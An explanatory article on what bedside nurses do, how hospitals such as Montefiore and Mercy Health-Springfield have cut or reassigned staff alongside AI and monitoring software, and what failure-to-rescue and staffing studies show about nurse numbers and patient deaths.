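# What Bedside Nurses Catch, and How to Test and Oversee AI That Replaces Them

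## Bedside nursing and the parts of it that AI is taking over

Bedside nursing is the care nurses give to patients staying in a hospital. Registered nurses (RNs) are the licensed nurses who assess patients and are responsible for their nursing care. They give medicines, dress wounds, carry out doctors' orders and teach patients how to look after themselves at home. They also watch for changes in a patient's condition, because a patient on an ordinary ward can get much worse within hours and a nurse is usually the first clinician in a position to notice.

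Hospitals now buy artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work. Some products draft a nurse's notes or sort the alarms from heart monitors. Others are clinical AI agents, which carry out care tasks with several steps, such as phoning a patient, answering questions and writing up the call. In 2026 two American hospitals cut jobs. A union or a journalist described each cut as replacement by AI, but both hospitals described the change differently. Judging what work the cuts removed requires knowing who does what on a ward.

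### Who is on the ward at night

One example is a 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. shift on a medical-surgical unit, the general ward for adults who are recovering from an operation or have an illness such as pneumonia. The day nurse hands over five patients to the night RN. That is an ordinary load. A nurse manager on a heart unit at Cleveland Clinic, a large Ohio hospital, puts the typical assignment at four to five.

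A nursing assistant, who works under the RN's direction, goes from room to room every few hours to measure vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and blood oxygen level. The assistant also washes patients and helps them to the toilet. One experienced RN, the charge nurse, runs the shift, assigns patients to nurses and helps when a colleague has too much to do. The medical team that planned the treatment went home in the evening, and a single doctor on call may cover several wards until morning.

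Staff enter what they measure, give and observe into the electronic health record (EHR), the computer system that holds a patient's notes, orders and test results. Software can use those entries to compute an early warning score, a number that flags patients at risk of deterioration, a worsening that can end in intensive care, cardiac arrest or death if nobody acts. Some patients are also on telemetry, in which electrodes on the chest and a small transmitter send the heart's rhythm to a screen elsewhere all night. A monitor technician (or telemetry technician) watches many patients' rhythms on that screen at once.

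Suppose that at 2 a.m. the assistant records a fast breathing rate, 26 breaths a minute, in a man who had bowel surgery two days ago. To help him, the RN has to see the number, go and look at him, decide whether he is in pain or developing an infection, phone the doctor, and phone again if the doctor does not come. If he looks sick enough, the RN can call the rapid response team, which comes to any ward patient who is deteriorating. The team is usually an intensive care nurse and a respiratory therapist, sometimes with a doctor. Researchers look for failures in this process by measuring failure to rescue, the share of patients with a treatable complication who die. Several of the steps depend on people other than the RN, so a hospital can weaken the process even if it cuts no nurses.

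### Four meanings of "replacement"

A hospital can eliminate a post. It can move the person who watches patients from the ward to a desk in another building. It can give an AI one task and leave the nurse the rest. Or it can keep every post and use the time that software saves to give each nurse more patients.

Headlines lump these changes together, though they put patients at risk in different ways. When a hospital cuts a post, it also loses whatever the person in that post did beyond the job description. If it assigns more patients to each nurse instead, all the nurses keep their jobs, but every patient on the ward may get less of a nurse's attention. One change can also lead to another, as it did for a group of nurses in New York.

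### Montefiore: chart reviewers, not bedside nurses

On May 28, 2026, Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx gave 12 nurses 45 days' written notice that their positions would end, according to the Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026). Their jobs ended on July 12. All 12 worked in utilization review, not at the bedside. Utilization review nurses read patients' charts and show insurers that the care a doctor ordered is medically necessary, so that the insurer pays for it.

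In *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA) says Montefiore replaced the 12 with AI-powered software from Datavant, a health-data company. The union warns that software may drop complicated cases, which can mean a missed diagnosis or an operation that the insurer doesn't approve. Marilyn Shuler, one of the 12, had worked at Montefiore for 39 years and asked the hospital to stop the layoffs and keep a licensed nurse on the final review.

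Montefiore disputes this. Joe Solmonese, a senior vice president, called the union's version "inaccurate and misleading", and a spokesperson told the Bronx Times that the technology was a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process". Ajita Mathew, another Montefiore nurse, told the same newspaper that management had told the nurses that Datavant was not AI and that "someone" would click on the needed parts of a chart and send them to the insurer. She could not tell whether a nurse or a machine would do this.

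After a 41-day strike that ended in February, the review nurses had to start using Datavant's tool, which shortens the process of sending patient information to insurers. They thought it was meant to clear the backlog from the strike, The Real News Network reported, but the hospital told them to keep using it after the number of cases returned to normal. A few months later, the hospital laid them off and eliminated the whole department.

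The strike also won the nurses a contract clause on AI. If the technology causes "a diminishment" in staffing, Montefiore has to meet with the union to avoid the harm. *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI* (Hughes, 2026), published in December by the labor magazine Labor Notes, reports that the nurses have filed a grievance because no such meeting took place. Montefiore's executives say they do not know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the clause may not apply. That may be a sound reading of the contract, but it is an uncomfortable position for a hospital that also has to know how the service handles difficult cases.

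Montefiore removed 12 trained chart readers but kept its bedside nurses, and it still sends records to insurers. The danger the union describes comes from insurers refusing coverage, and a patient who deteriorates at 2 a.m. has the same people around as before. However, Shuler told The Guardian that the work often involved complex discussions about medication changes and discharge planning, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026). A nurse reading charts for an insurer may well notice something that matters for the patient, though the union has given no count of how often that happened.

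### Springfield: the people who watched the heart monitors

The cuts at Mercy Health-Springfield Regional Medical Center in Ohio affect work much closer to the patient. In November 2026 the hospital announced that it was phasing out its telemetry technicians. The Springfield News-Sun broke the story, and *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI* (Wilkins, 2026) put the number of technicians in the dozens. The hospital's spokesperson said it was "upgrading patient monitoring technology" to bring critical information closer to the bedside. The term AI comes from Wilkins and does not appear in the hospital statements that Wilkins quotes.

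Who judges the alarms matters more than whether the new system counts as AI. Computers have read heart rhythms for a long time. In 2020, Catholic Health World described how this worked at an unrelated hospital group in Missouri, also called Mercy. Algorithms in the monitor raised alarms, and a technician decided whether each was real, such as a medical emergency, or false, such as a dead battery. Only a small share needed an immediate response. The technician filtered the alarms before they reached the nurse. A hospital that removes the technician needs software that sorts alarms at least as well, or its nurses will have to sort them between other jobs.

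Mercy Health has not said publicly which product takes over in Springfield, but its parent company's plans give some idea of what it may look like. Bon Secours Mercy Health signed a ten-year agreement with the device maker Philips in 2024 to standardize patient monitoring in all 49 of its hospitals, according to MedCity News' *What Bon Secours’ 10-Year Partnership with Philips Hopes to Achieve* (2024). Every nurse will carry a smartphone that shows the heart rhythm and receives the alarm. If the nurse is busy with another patient, the system automatically passes the alarm to a colleague. Jodi Pahl, a chief nursing officer at the company, also expected the system to filter out nuisance alarms. Installation takes up the first three years of the agreement, so it would finish in 2027. Nobody has publicly tied the Springfield cuts to this agreement.

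The new equipment copies rhythm strips into the record, which nurses at these hospitals had been doing by hand. It also passes alarms to nurses automatically, so a technician doesn't have to get through to a nurse who is busy. Wilkins lists several risks: more false alarms for nurses who are already tired of them, exposure to internet outages and cyberattacks, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. These risks are known from elsewhere. Springfield has no results yet, and the only local evidence so far is a comment on Facebook from someone who had spoken to several nurses and expected them to end up with more work. The technicians' union, SEIU District 1199, was meeting with the hospital about what happens to its members.

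Springfield removes the person whose main duty was to watch the screen. The monitors and the RNs stay, and the RNs will now get the alarms directly while they care for their other patients.

### Virtual nurses: a watcher somewhere else

The Missouri technicians of 2020 are an example of the milder change, in which people still watch the patients but do so from somewhere else. They sat in hubs at two hospitals in the St. Louis area and covered three more hospitals in other towns. Virtual nurses take this further. They are normally licensed nurses who work remotely through a camera and a screen, and they may go through admission questions, explain discharge instructions or watch patients who might fall. The American Hospital Association's *Technology-enabled Care* (2026) identifies patient monitoring, telepresence and AI that works in the background during care as technologies that will continue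 to change how hospitals deliver care.

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes how this can feel on the ward. It is a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. It opens with Susan, an invented nurse on a 12-hour night shift that AI scheduling software assigned to her against her wishes. Susan has just gone to check on one patient when an alert from a virtual nurse sends her to another who is at risk of falling. She never learns the virtual nurse's name or location. The hospital also has an "AI nurse", software on a wall screen that handles discharges. When it cannot understand an older man's accent, he throws a shoe at it.

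Wells and Park assembled Susan's night from the experiences of real nurses, so each event has happened to somebody, but the story doesn't show how often. It does show what a hospital gains and loses with remote monitoring. A remote nurse with cameras in many rooms may spot a patient climbing out of bed in 412 while the only nurse nearby is behind the door of 403. But the remote nurse can't catch the patient and has no way of knowing what Susan was about to find in 403. The hospital has kept the watcher's human judgment but given up the watcher's hands and presence in the room, which the bedside nurse now supplies for both of them.

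### Nurse Co-Pilot: one task for the AI

In April 2026 Hippocratic AI, a California company that makes voice agents for health care, launched Nurse Co-Pilot for hospital patients. It developed the product with Cincinnati Children's, OhioHealth and Cleveland Clinic. The agent's four jobs are all teaching. It tells new patients what to expect, explains their illness and care during the stay, goes through their medicines, and prepares family members for life after discharge.

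With Hippocratic AI's *Nurse Co-Pilot*, the nurse picks a patient and a topic in the EHR, and an AI agent calls the patient's own phone and talks with them for 10 to 15 minutes. The software then writes a note in the record and keeps a full transcript. According to the product page, it also flags anything the nurse should know, such as a worry the patient voiced or a symptom that needs attention. The nurse starts every call and reviews every result, and no nursing job is eliminated. On its page for *Polaris 5.0*, the company markets its clinical voice AI as "non-diagnostic", at prices from $9 an hour.

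Hippocratic AI claims that this gives each nurse one to four hours back per shift, or more than three according to its product page. Fierce Healthcare's *Hippocratic AI rolls out 2 new tools aimed at expanding clinical access* attributes the figure to the company. Three hours seems high, because it equals 12 to 18 conversations of that length, or two to four per patient every shift for a nurse with five patients, and a patient needs the admission talk only once. One hour, or about one call per patient, is more plausible, before subtracting the time the nurse spends reading the summaries.

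When a voice agent takes over teaching patients about their medication, the hospital also loses a chance for a nurse to observe them. A nurse who spends fifteen minutes explaining pills to a man may notice that he is gray, short of breath, or more confused than he was at noon. A voice agent can hear some of these signs, and Hippocratic AI advertises that its model recognizes coughs, but an agent on the phone cannot see the man's color. If the nurse spends the saved time in patients' rooms, as the company intends, patients may still be better off.

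Other products take over nurses' writing rather than their talking. Bruce (2026) reported in November, in *Microsoft tests Dragon Copilot nursing AI beyond med-surg units*, that Microsoft is testing its nursing assistant on more kinds of ward.

### More patients for each nurse

Hospitals can also use the saved time to assign each nurse more patients. A nurse with five patients in a 12-hour shift has 2.4 hours for each. If software took over three hours of that work, each patient would need only 1.8 hours of the nurse's time, and in theory the nurse could take a sixth patient and most of a seventh. None of the hospitals above has announced such a step, and it would be hard to see from outside because it involves no layoffs or press conference.

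Hospital executives tend to say that talk of mass replacement is overblown, and they are partly right. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems redeploy staff in the AI era*, Lee Schwamm, chief digital health officer at Yale's health system, said that almost all of the system's AI and automation had changed people's daily work or allowed it to "eliminate vacancies", while existing staff kept their jobs. He did not say which vacancies. If they were for office staff, patients will hardly notice, but if they were for nurses, the staff on shift will have to carry on without the help they were waiting for.

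In all of these cases, someone had to describe the work as a set of tasks before the hospital could hand it over. Mercy Health's *Telemetry Tech*, the job advertisement for the Springfield technicians, lists interpreting the monitors, reporting changes in rhythm, documenting patient data, fetching supplies, carrying specimens to the laboratory, coordinating communication for the unit, and escalating problems through the chain of command "when appropriate". The list is fairly good. Software can plausibly interpret the monitors, and a phone system can pass on an alarm. But the advertisement doesn't explain how to judge when a concern should be escalated, and its list may not include everything that kept patients safe.

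## Failure to rescue: what the measure shows about noticing and responding

No hospital records how often its staff correctly judge when to escalate a problem, but researchers can measure failure to rescue, the proportion of patients with a complication who die. A complication is a new problem that arises during treatment, such as pneumonia or internal bleeding. Hospitals cannot prevent every complication, but a hospital that notices complications early and treats them quickly should lose fewer of the patients who have them.

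### The formula

Failure to rescue is easy to confuse with two other rates:

- Complication rate = patients with a complication ÷ all patients
- Failure to rescue = deaths among patients with a complication ÷ patients with a complication
- Death rate = deaths ÷ all patients

If everyone who dies had a complication first, the death rate equals the complication rate multiplied by failure to rescue. Here are three invented hospitals that each operate on 1,000 patients:

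| Hospital | Patients with a complication | Deaths among them | Complication rate | Failure to rescue | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 16 | 20% | 8% | 1.6% |
| B | 200 | 40 | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| C | 80 | 16 | 8% | 20% | 1.6% |

A and B have equal complication rates, but 24 more people die at B. Fewer patients develop complications at C, perhaps because they were healthier to begin with, so C has as few deaths as A. But a patient who does develop a complication at C is as likely to die as one at B.

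### Why researchers look at deaths after complications

Silber, Williams and colleagues introduced the measure in *Hospital and patient characteristics associated with death after surgery* (1992). They studied 5,972 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65, who had a planned gallbladder removal or an operation to remove prostate tissue through the urethra. They calculated rates of complications, death and failure to rescue, and examined which patient and hospital characteristics predicted each. Complications depended mainly on the patients, and deaths depended on both patients and hospitals. Failure to rescue depended more on the hospital and less on how ill patients were when admitted.

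A man of 80 with bad lungs is more likely than a healthy man of 50 to get pneumonia, whichever hospital he goes to, but the hospital determines whether he gets antibiotics at 3 a.m. or after the morning round. But *Failure to Rescue* (Tokareva and Romano, 2025), a primer for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), lists old age, frailty and poverty among the things that make death after a complication more likely. A fair comparison between hospitals has to adjust for such differences.

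In 2009 a University of Michigan team led by Amir Ghaferi tested the idea on a much larger group, 84,730 general and vascular surgery patients at 186 hospitals. Becker's ASC reported the results in *U Michigan Study Finds Surgery Complication Rates Not an Accurate Predictor*. The team ranked the hospitals by risk-adjusted death rate and divided them into five groups. In the best group 3.5% of patients died, and in the worst 6.9%. Major complications were almost equally common, at 16.2% and 18.2%. But among patients who had a major complication, 12.5% died in the best group and 21.4% in the worst.

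Multiplying the complication rate by the failure-to-rescue rate gives about 39 deaths after major complications per 1,000 patients at the worst hospitals and about 20 at the best. Matching the best hospitals' complication rate alone would have lowered the worst hospitals' figure to 35, while matching their failure-to-rescue rate alone would have lowered it to 23.

Lung surgery shows a similar pattern, but it is easy to read too much into the evidence. *Failure to Rescue and Lung Resections for Lung Cancer*, a review, cites a comparison of the hospitals with the highest and lowest failure-to-rescue rates. After a complication, 9.1% of patients died in the first group and 2.4% in the second. The researchers had sorted the hospitals by this rate, so a large gap was inevitable. The complication rates are more informative. Hospitals with more deaths did not have more complications (36.6%, against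 42.1% in the other group). The review attributes the gap in deaths to how promptly staff recognized and escalated problems, but these figures don't measure timing.

### Patients per nurse

The best-known evidence on nurses comes from Pennsylvania. For *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction* (2002), Aiken, Clarke and colleagues mailed a survey to a random half of the state's registered nurses, asking how many patients each had cared for on their last shift. About half replied. The team used answers from 10,184 hospital nurses to calculate the average patient load at each of 168 hospitals, then linked those loads to the discharge records of 232,342 patients who had general, orthopedic or vascular surgery in 1998 and 1999. Of these patients, 23.2% had a major complication, and 8.4% of those with a complication died within 30 days of admission.

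For each extra patient per nurse, the odds of death after a complication were 7% higher (95% confidence interval 2% to 11%). Odds are deaths divided by survivors, so a 7% rise in odds is a smaller rise in the probability of death. Aiken and colleagues estimated that if every hospital had given its nurses six patients rather than four, there would have been 8.7 more deaths per 1,000 patients with complications, and with eight rather than four, 18.2 more. They adjusted these estimates for the patients' age, illnesses and type of surgery, and for the hospital's size, teaching status and technology.

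Aiken and colleagues describe RNs as an "around-the-clock surveillance system". Surveillance here means that nurses repeatedly look at a patient, interpret what they see and decide whether to act. That would explain the result, but the team didn't observe any nurse doing it. The study also compares hospitals at one point in time, so it can't show whether the shortage of nurses caused the deaths.

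In the same year, Needleman, Buerhaus and colleagues (2002) analyzed about 6 million discharges from 799 hospitals in 11 states in *Nurse-staffing levels and the quality of care in hospitals*. They measured hours of nursing care per patient per day and defined failure to rescue as death from any of five kinds of complication, including pneumonia and sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Surgical patients had lower failure to rescue where RNs gave more hours of care (P=0.008). Medical patients, those in hospital for an illness rather than an operation, had lower failure to rescue where RNs provided a larger share of the nursing hours, but this evidence was weaker and only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (P=0.05).

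The team found no link between RN staffing and the overall rate of death in hospital. AHRQ, which helped fund the work, opened its summary by reporting a "direct link" between RN staffing and whether patients develop complications or die, and mentioned only near the end that overall deaths showed no association. Both results can be true, because many people who die in hospital have illnesses that nursing could not reverse, and their deaths may hide a small effect of staffing on other patients. Still, Aiken and colleagues found a link with overall deaths among surgical patients, and it remained when they counted only deaths in hospital, so the time window doesn't explain the disagreement.

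Later work mostly supports the link between RN staffing and failure to rescue. *Are hospital nurse staffing practices associated with postoperative cardiac events and death?*, a systematic review, found 13 studies of RN staffing and failure to rescue within 30 days. Nine reported a significant link, two had mixed results and two found no significant link. Aiken is an author of at least five of the nine, so those nine are not all independent.

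### Doctors also differ between hospitals

A hospital with many nurses may also have more doctors. Mathias (2019), in *Hospital staffing models associated with failure to rescue rates*, summarizes a Michigan study of 44,567 surgical patients that divided hospitals into thirds. Failure to rescue was 8.9% in the lowest third and 19.9% in the highest. The two groups differed in several ways:

| Feature | Lowest failure to rescue | Highest failure to rescue |
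|---|---|---|
| Intensive care run by its own specialist doctors (a "closed" unit) | 56% | 20% |
| Board-certified intensive care specialists | 88% | 60% |
| Hospitalists (doctors who work only with hospital patients) | 85% | 20% |
| Residents (doctors in training) | 62% | 40% |
| Overnight cover | 75% | 45% |
| Dedicated rapid response team | 90% | 60% |

Most of these rows concern doctors, and nurses appear mainly as part of the rapid response team. The list omits the number of ward nurses, though Tokareva and Romano cite a 2015 review that linked lower nurse staffing to higher failure to rescue. Aiken and colleagues adjusted for teaching status, which partly accounts for residents, but not for hospitalists or overnight cover. Some of the deaths that seem linked to heavy nursing workloads may therefore reflect the absence of a doctor at night.

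*Impact of Residents’ Mass Resignation in Cardiovascular Surgery* compares heart and blood vessel operations in South Korea before and after resident doctors resigned en masse. Deaths within 30 days did not rise, and the raw failure-to-rescue rate did not change significantly. After adjustment for other risk factors, however, the residents' absence predicted a higher rate. This evidence is modest because it compares different years, and other things may have changed between them. But the failure-to-rescue rate can evidently change when doctors leave, so it doesn't measure nursing alone.

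According to *Better care for surgical patients* (2019), a brief that Ghaferi wrote for the University of Michigan's Institute for Healthcare Policy & Innovation (IHPI), staffing ratios, technology and teaching status explain only a third of the variation in rescue rates. Ghaferi points to safety attitudes and teamwork as further causes. These probably matter, but they can't explain all of the other two thirds, because some of the variation between hospitals is chance.

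### Recognize, relay, react

Nurses and doctors both affect the failure-to-rescue rate because a rescue depends on both. *Failure to rescue deteriorating patients* (Burke, Downey and Almoudaris, 2022) reviewed the research and identified three points at which a rescue can fail. Staff may not recognize the complication, may not relay what they know, or may not react properly and in time.

The patient from the night shift is breathing 26 times a minute two days after bowel surgery. He may be in pain, or his bowel may be leaking where the surgeon joined it.

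| Stage | What the RN usually does | What needs a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize | Sees the reading, examines him and suspects a complication | Makes the diagnosis, often with a scan |
| Relay | Phones the doctor and explains the concern, then phones again or calls the rapid response team | Takes the concern seriously and involves a surgeon |
| React | Draws blood, gives the antibiotics and fluids a doctor has ordered, keeps checking him | Orders treatment, operates if the bowel is leaking |

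The first two stages usually begin with the nurse. According to *How human factors affect escalation of care*, bedside staff must usually start escalation, which means passing a concern to someone with the power to act and persisting until that person does. In our example, the on-call doctor will probably not see the man unless someone phones. But the RN cannot repair his leaking bowel, so if the RN calls at 2:05 and the surgeon arrives at 7:00, he may die because of a delay that no extra ward nurse would have prevented.

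His death would look the same in the statistics as one where nobody had entered the room all night. To find out which stage failed, someone has to review the case record and establish who knew what, and when.

Tokareva and Romano list six types of intervention from the 2022 review that can reduce failure to rescue. Four come under recognition, one under relaying and one under reacting. The recognition group includes staffing levels, early warning systems and rapid response teams, although the job of those teams is largely to react. A hospital that buys a better alarm improves recognition, but the patient benefits only if staff also relay the warning and react to it.

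### Where the count goes wrong

Researchers usually find complications by searching the diagnosis codes in discharge records. A simple search will miss a death from an infection that nobody coded, so Aiken and colleagues assumed that every patient who died had had a complication. This keeps all the deaths in the count, including sudden ones that nobody could have prevented. As a result, their figures for failure to rescue and for overall mortality contain the same 4,535 deaths, so the two results, each a 7% rise in the odds, are not separate pieces of evidence.

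Failure to rescue doesn't count the complications that nurses prevent, so it can make good care look worse. When nurses prevent mild complications, the remaining ones are harder to recover from. Suppose the nurses at hospital A start spotting breathing trouble early enough to prevent 50 cases of mild pneumonia. The hospital now has 150 complications instead of 200, but still has 16 deaths, so its failure-to-rescue rate rises from 8% to 10.7%.

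Failure to rescue counts some expected deaths as failures. A woman with advanced cancer may develop pneumonia and choose comfort rather than intensive care. Her death counts as a failure even if her nurses noticed the pneumonia within the hour and did what she wanted. This problem is smaller for planned surgery, where the patient and the surgeon both expected recovery, which is one reason to trust the surgical results more than the medical ones.

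A hospital's failure-to-rescue rate also depends on how thoroughly it records complications. If hospital B codes 200 more minor complications, its rate falls from 20% (40 in 200) to 10% (40 in 400), even though no more patients survive. This could bias the nursing studies, because nurses with fewer patients may write fuller notes. Better recording can't be the whole explanation in Pennsylvania, where staffing was also linked to deaths among all surgical patients, because coding doesn't change how many people had surgery or died. Needleman and colleagues found no link between staffing and overall deaths, so better recording remains a possible explanation for their results.

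Studies also define failure to rescue differently. *Trends and Variations in the Rates of Hospital Complications* reports that Aiken and colleagues searched for 39 kinds of clinical event, while AHRQ's version of the measure used six complications. *Failure to Rescue After Surgery for Pancreatic Cancer* reports pooled rates of 13.2%, 10.3% and 7.4%, depending on which complications the studies counted and how long they followed patients. The 8.4% in Pennsylvania and the 19.9% in Michigan's worst third are therefore not comparable.

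Medicare has fixed some of these problems. Its revised measure covers a more uniform group of surgical patients, leaves out those whose only complication began before admission, and counts all deaths within 30 days of the operation, so a hospital can't improve its score by discharging patients early. Tokareva and Romano report that Medicare adopted the measure for fiscal year 2027, using data from July 2023 to June 2025.

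### What the rate can reveal about nurses

Across hundreds of hospitals, failure to rescue tends to be lower where there are more RNs. Neither 2002 study found a similar benefit from more aides or more practical nurses, who have less training than RNs. This fits the idea that RNs save lives by noticing trouble and getting help, and is a reason to be cautious about replacing them with less trained staff. But the rate can't separate the effect of a nurse noticing trouble from that of a doctor arriving promptly, and it is not useful for judging an individual nurse.

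Failure to rescue is also a poor way for a single hospital to detect harm from a staffing change. Suppose a change raised the rate from 8% to 9%, slightly more than Aiken and colleagues would expect if each nurse went from four patients to six. The hospital would need about 12,000 patients with complications before the change and 12,000 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual level of significance. Hospital A has 200 such patients a year, so it would need 60 years of data before the change and 60 after. If Springfield's rate looks unchanged a year after the telemetry technicians leave, that will be very weak evidence that the change was safe.

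## Does care get worse when nurses are fewer or are replaced by other staff?

Since one hospital's own figures can't settle this, the useful evidence comes from large groups of hospitals, or from changes that affected a whole country. Most of it concerns shortages of nurses. It bears on AI through an argument in four steps:

1. More patients die when nurses are fewer.
2. The shortage of nurses causes those deaths, and not something else that tends to go wrong at the same time.
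3. What patients lose in a shortage is mainly monitoring: someone who looks at them, notices a change and gets help.
4. Therefore anything that replaces nurses has to supply monitoring.

Staffing figures can test the claims about deaths and their cause, but they are little help in testing the claim about monitoring because rosters don't record what staff noticed.

The two large American studies from 2002 compared different hospitals, and hospitals with plenty of nurses may also be better in other ways. Comparing the same ward at different times avoids much of that problem.

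### The same ward on better and worse days

*Nursing Team Composition and Mortality Following Acute Hospital Admission* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2024) linked the staff rosters of 185 medical, surgical and intensive care wards in four English hospital groups to the records of 626,313 adult admissions between April 2015 and March 2020. Every patient stayed at least one night, and 31,885 (5.1%) died within 30 days of admission, some after going home.

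For each ward and each day, the team divided RN hours by the number of patients. The average was 5.3 RN hours per patient per day. A day counted as low if the ward's RN hours per patient were below that ward's own average, regardless of its patients' needs. By that rule, 45.2% of patient-days were low.

A low day was roughly like giving each nurse one more patient, which isn't an extreme shortage. The full project report, *Consequences, costs and cost-effectiveness of workforce configurations in English acute hospitals* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2025), puts the average shortfall on low days at 0.87 RN hours per patient, or 52 minutes. Over 24 hours, 5.3 RN hours per patient means one RN for every 4.5 patients, and 52 minutes less means one for every 5.4.

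The team counted low days only during the first five days of a stay. Otherwise, patients who stayed for weeks, who tend to be sicker, would have had more low days just because they stayed longer.

Each day of low RN staffing was associated with a 7.9% higher hazard of death (95% confidence interval 7% to 9%), after adjusting for age, diagnosis, other illnesses and whether the admission was an emergency. The hazard is roughly the chance that a patient who is still alive will die on a given day. The increases multiply, so three such days are associated with a hazard about 26% higher (1.079³ ≈ 1.26). A patient who would otherwise have had a 4% risk of dying would have a risk of about 5%.

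Patients also seemed to benefit when a ward had more RNs than usual. When the team raised the cutoff for a low day to 110% of the ward's average, the increase in hazard per low day grew to 12%.

The studies all linked lower nurse staffing to more deaths, and the effects are large, but their exact size is far from settled. In Pennsylvania, a comparison of hospitals' usual workloads found that each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of death. In England, a single day of a similar shortage was associated with a slightly larger increase. *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality*, an earlier English study of 138,133 patients, reported an increase of only 3% for each day of low staffing.

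A ward's building, specialty and usual doctors stay much the same from day to day, so they can't explain the English result, but crowding might. A day can count as low-staffed because a nurse phoned in sick or because four emergency patients arrived overnight, and a full ward also stretches the doctors, the laboratory and the scanner. The result for nursing assistants gives some reason to suspect crowding. A day of low assistant staffing went with a 7.2% higher hazard, almost as much as for RNs, though the shortfall was just 29 minutes per patient. Assistants may matter a great deal, or both numbers may partly measure how full the ward was.

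Griffiths and colleagues had no record of which doctors were on duty. They did add weekends and seasons to the model, because fewer doctors work on Sundays and wards are fuller in winter, and the estimates hardly changed. The estimates could also understate the benefit of extra nurses if managers send them to wards with unusually sick patients.

### What it would cost to fill the gaps

If the shortage does cause the deaths, preventing them is cheap. Saville, Jones and colleagues (2025) used the same data in *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* to estimate what would have happened if the hospitals had raised staffing to the ward's average on every day it fell below. They measured the benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health.

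| Who fills the gaps | Deaths avoided, of 31,885 | Extra staff cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent RNs and assistants | 6,527 | £2,778 |
| Permanent RNs only | 3,627 | £3,532 |
| Agency RNs and assistants, at the same cost as permanent staff | 2,477 | £7,320 |
| Agency RNs and assistants, at twice the cost | 2,477 | £14,639 |

Permanent staff would have added £197 to the cost of each admission. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges value for money for England's health service, regards anything below £10,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) as exceptionally good value.

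The 6,527 deaths that the model estimates could be prevented are about a fifth of all deaths in the study. Few hospital treatments could prevent that large a share, and this change would only bring poorly staffed days up to average, so there is reason to suspect that the estimate is too high.

After adjustment, patients whose first five days were all short of RNs stayed 69% longer. It is even harder to believe that staffing caused this, because 52 minutes of nursing a day seems unlikely to make so much difference. Wards whose patients are slow to leave may instead fill up and become short of RNs. If better staffing did shorten stays that much, it would pay for itself and save £4,728 per QALY. The £2,778 figure is safer because it leaves out length of stay.

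Saville and colleagues estimate that better staffing would have saved 4,902 patients who did not look very ill on admission (those with low early warning scores) and 141 with high scores. The low-score group was bigger, but the link between staffing and death was also weaker in the high-score group. They suggest that patients who are already very sick have less to gain from early treatment than those whose complications develop during the stay. This explanation would fit the idea that nurses save lives by noticing changes, but the researchers offered it after seeing the result.

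### How doctors and sicker patients get into the figures

The 2025 report by Griffiths and colleagues also gives a reason for caution about comparisons between hospitals. The team compared death rates at 138 English hospital groups. When they looked only at RNs, groups with more beds per RN had higher death rates (rate ratio 1.33, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.54). When they added doctors, therapists and support staff to the model, the ratio fell to 1.07 (0.88 to 1.31).

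Nurse and doctor numbers rose and fell together, so their effects are hard to separate in the model, and the interval is wide enough to include both no effect and a large one. Still, the drop adds to the suspicion that some of the effect attributed to nurses in the older studies was due to doctors. This problem matters less for the ward study.

A patient's own illness can also distort the figures. In *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*, Juvé-Udina, Adamuz and colleagues (2025) studied 183,085 patients at eight public hospitals in Catalonia, where a nurse on an ordinary ward had 10.5 patients on average. They divided the RN hours available on the ward by the hours each patient needed. Patients with more than 90% of the hours they needed were 59% less likely to die in hospital than the rest. But sicker patients tend to need more hours, so their illness can both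 lower their coverage and raise their risk of death.

Part of that gap comes from the formula. Suppose a ward has 2.6 RN hours per patient. A patient who needs 2.5 hours has full coverage, and one who needs 7 has 37%. Both have the same nurses, but the second is much sicker. The team adjusted for age, type of admission and reason for admission, but these only partly capture how ill each patient was, so the 59% is weak evidence.

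The review *Are hospital nurse staffing practices associated with postoperative cardiac events and death?* mostly supported a link between staffing and failure to rescue, but it found much weaker evidence of a link with deaths in hospital after surgery. Of 16 studies of RN staffing and these deaths, three found a significant link, five had mixed results and eight found none.

### Denmark: nurses who left to look after their children

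The best test would be to reduce the number of nurses at random. Denmark came close to doing this unintentionally in 1994, when the government began to offer parents up to a year of paid leave for each child under nine. More than 97% of Danish nurses were women, and many of them took the leave. Very few doctors did, so the policy created a shortage of nurses but not of doctors.

Hospitals couldn't replace the nurses who left, because new nurses needed a license, national agreements fixed their pay, and employers had to keep the old jobs open. *The Returns to Nursing* (Friedrich and Hackmann, 2021) found that the parental leave program reduced the number of nurses working in hospitals by 15% and in nursing homes by 10%. Some counties lost more nurses than others because more of their nurses had small children. Comparing those counties with the rest, before and after 1994, separates the effect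 of losing nurses from other changes in Danish health care.

Friedrich and Hackmann found that when nurse numbers fell, heart-attack patients were readmitted within 30 days much more often, but they found no evidence that more patients died in hospital. In nursing homes, however, deaths rose sharply. A press release on the study, Medical Xpress' *Generous parental leave leads to staff shortages, nursing home deaths* (2021), reports that each 1% fall in the number of nurses raised one-year mortality among residents aged 85 and over by 1.9%, or about 19% for a 10% fall. The release omits the finding on hospital deaths.

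The Danish hospital result is hard to reconcile with the English one. Danish hospitals lost 15% of their nurses, which is close to the shortfall on an English ward on a low-staffing day, about 16% of its usual RN hours. If a shortage of that size raised the hazard of death by 7.9% a day, Danish hospital deaths should have climbed noticeably.

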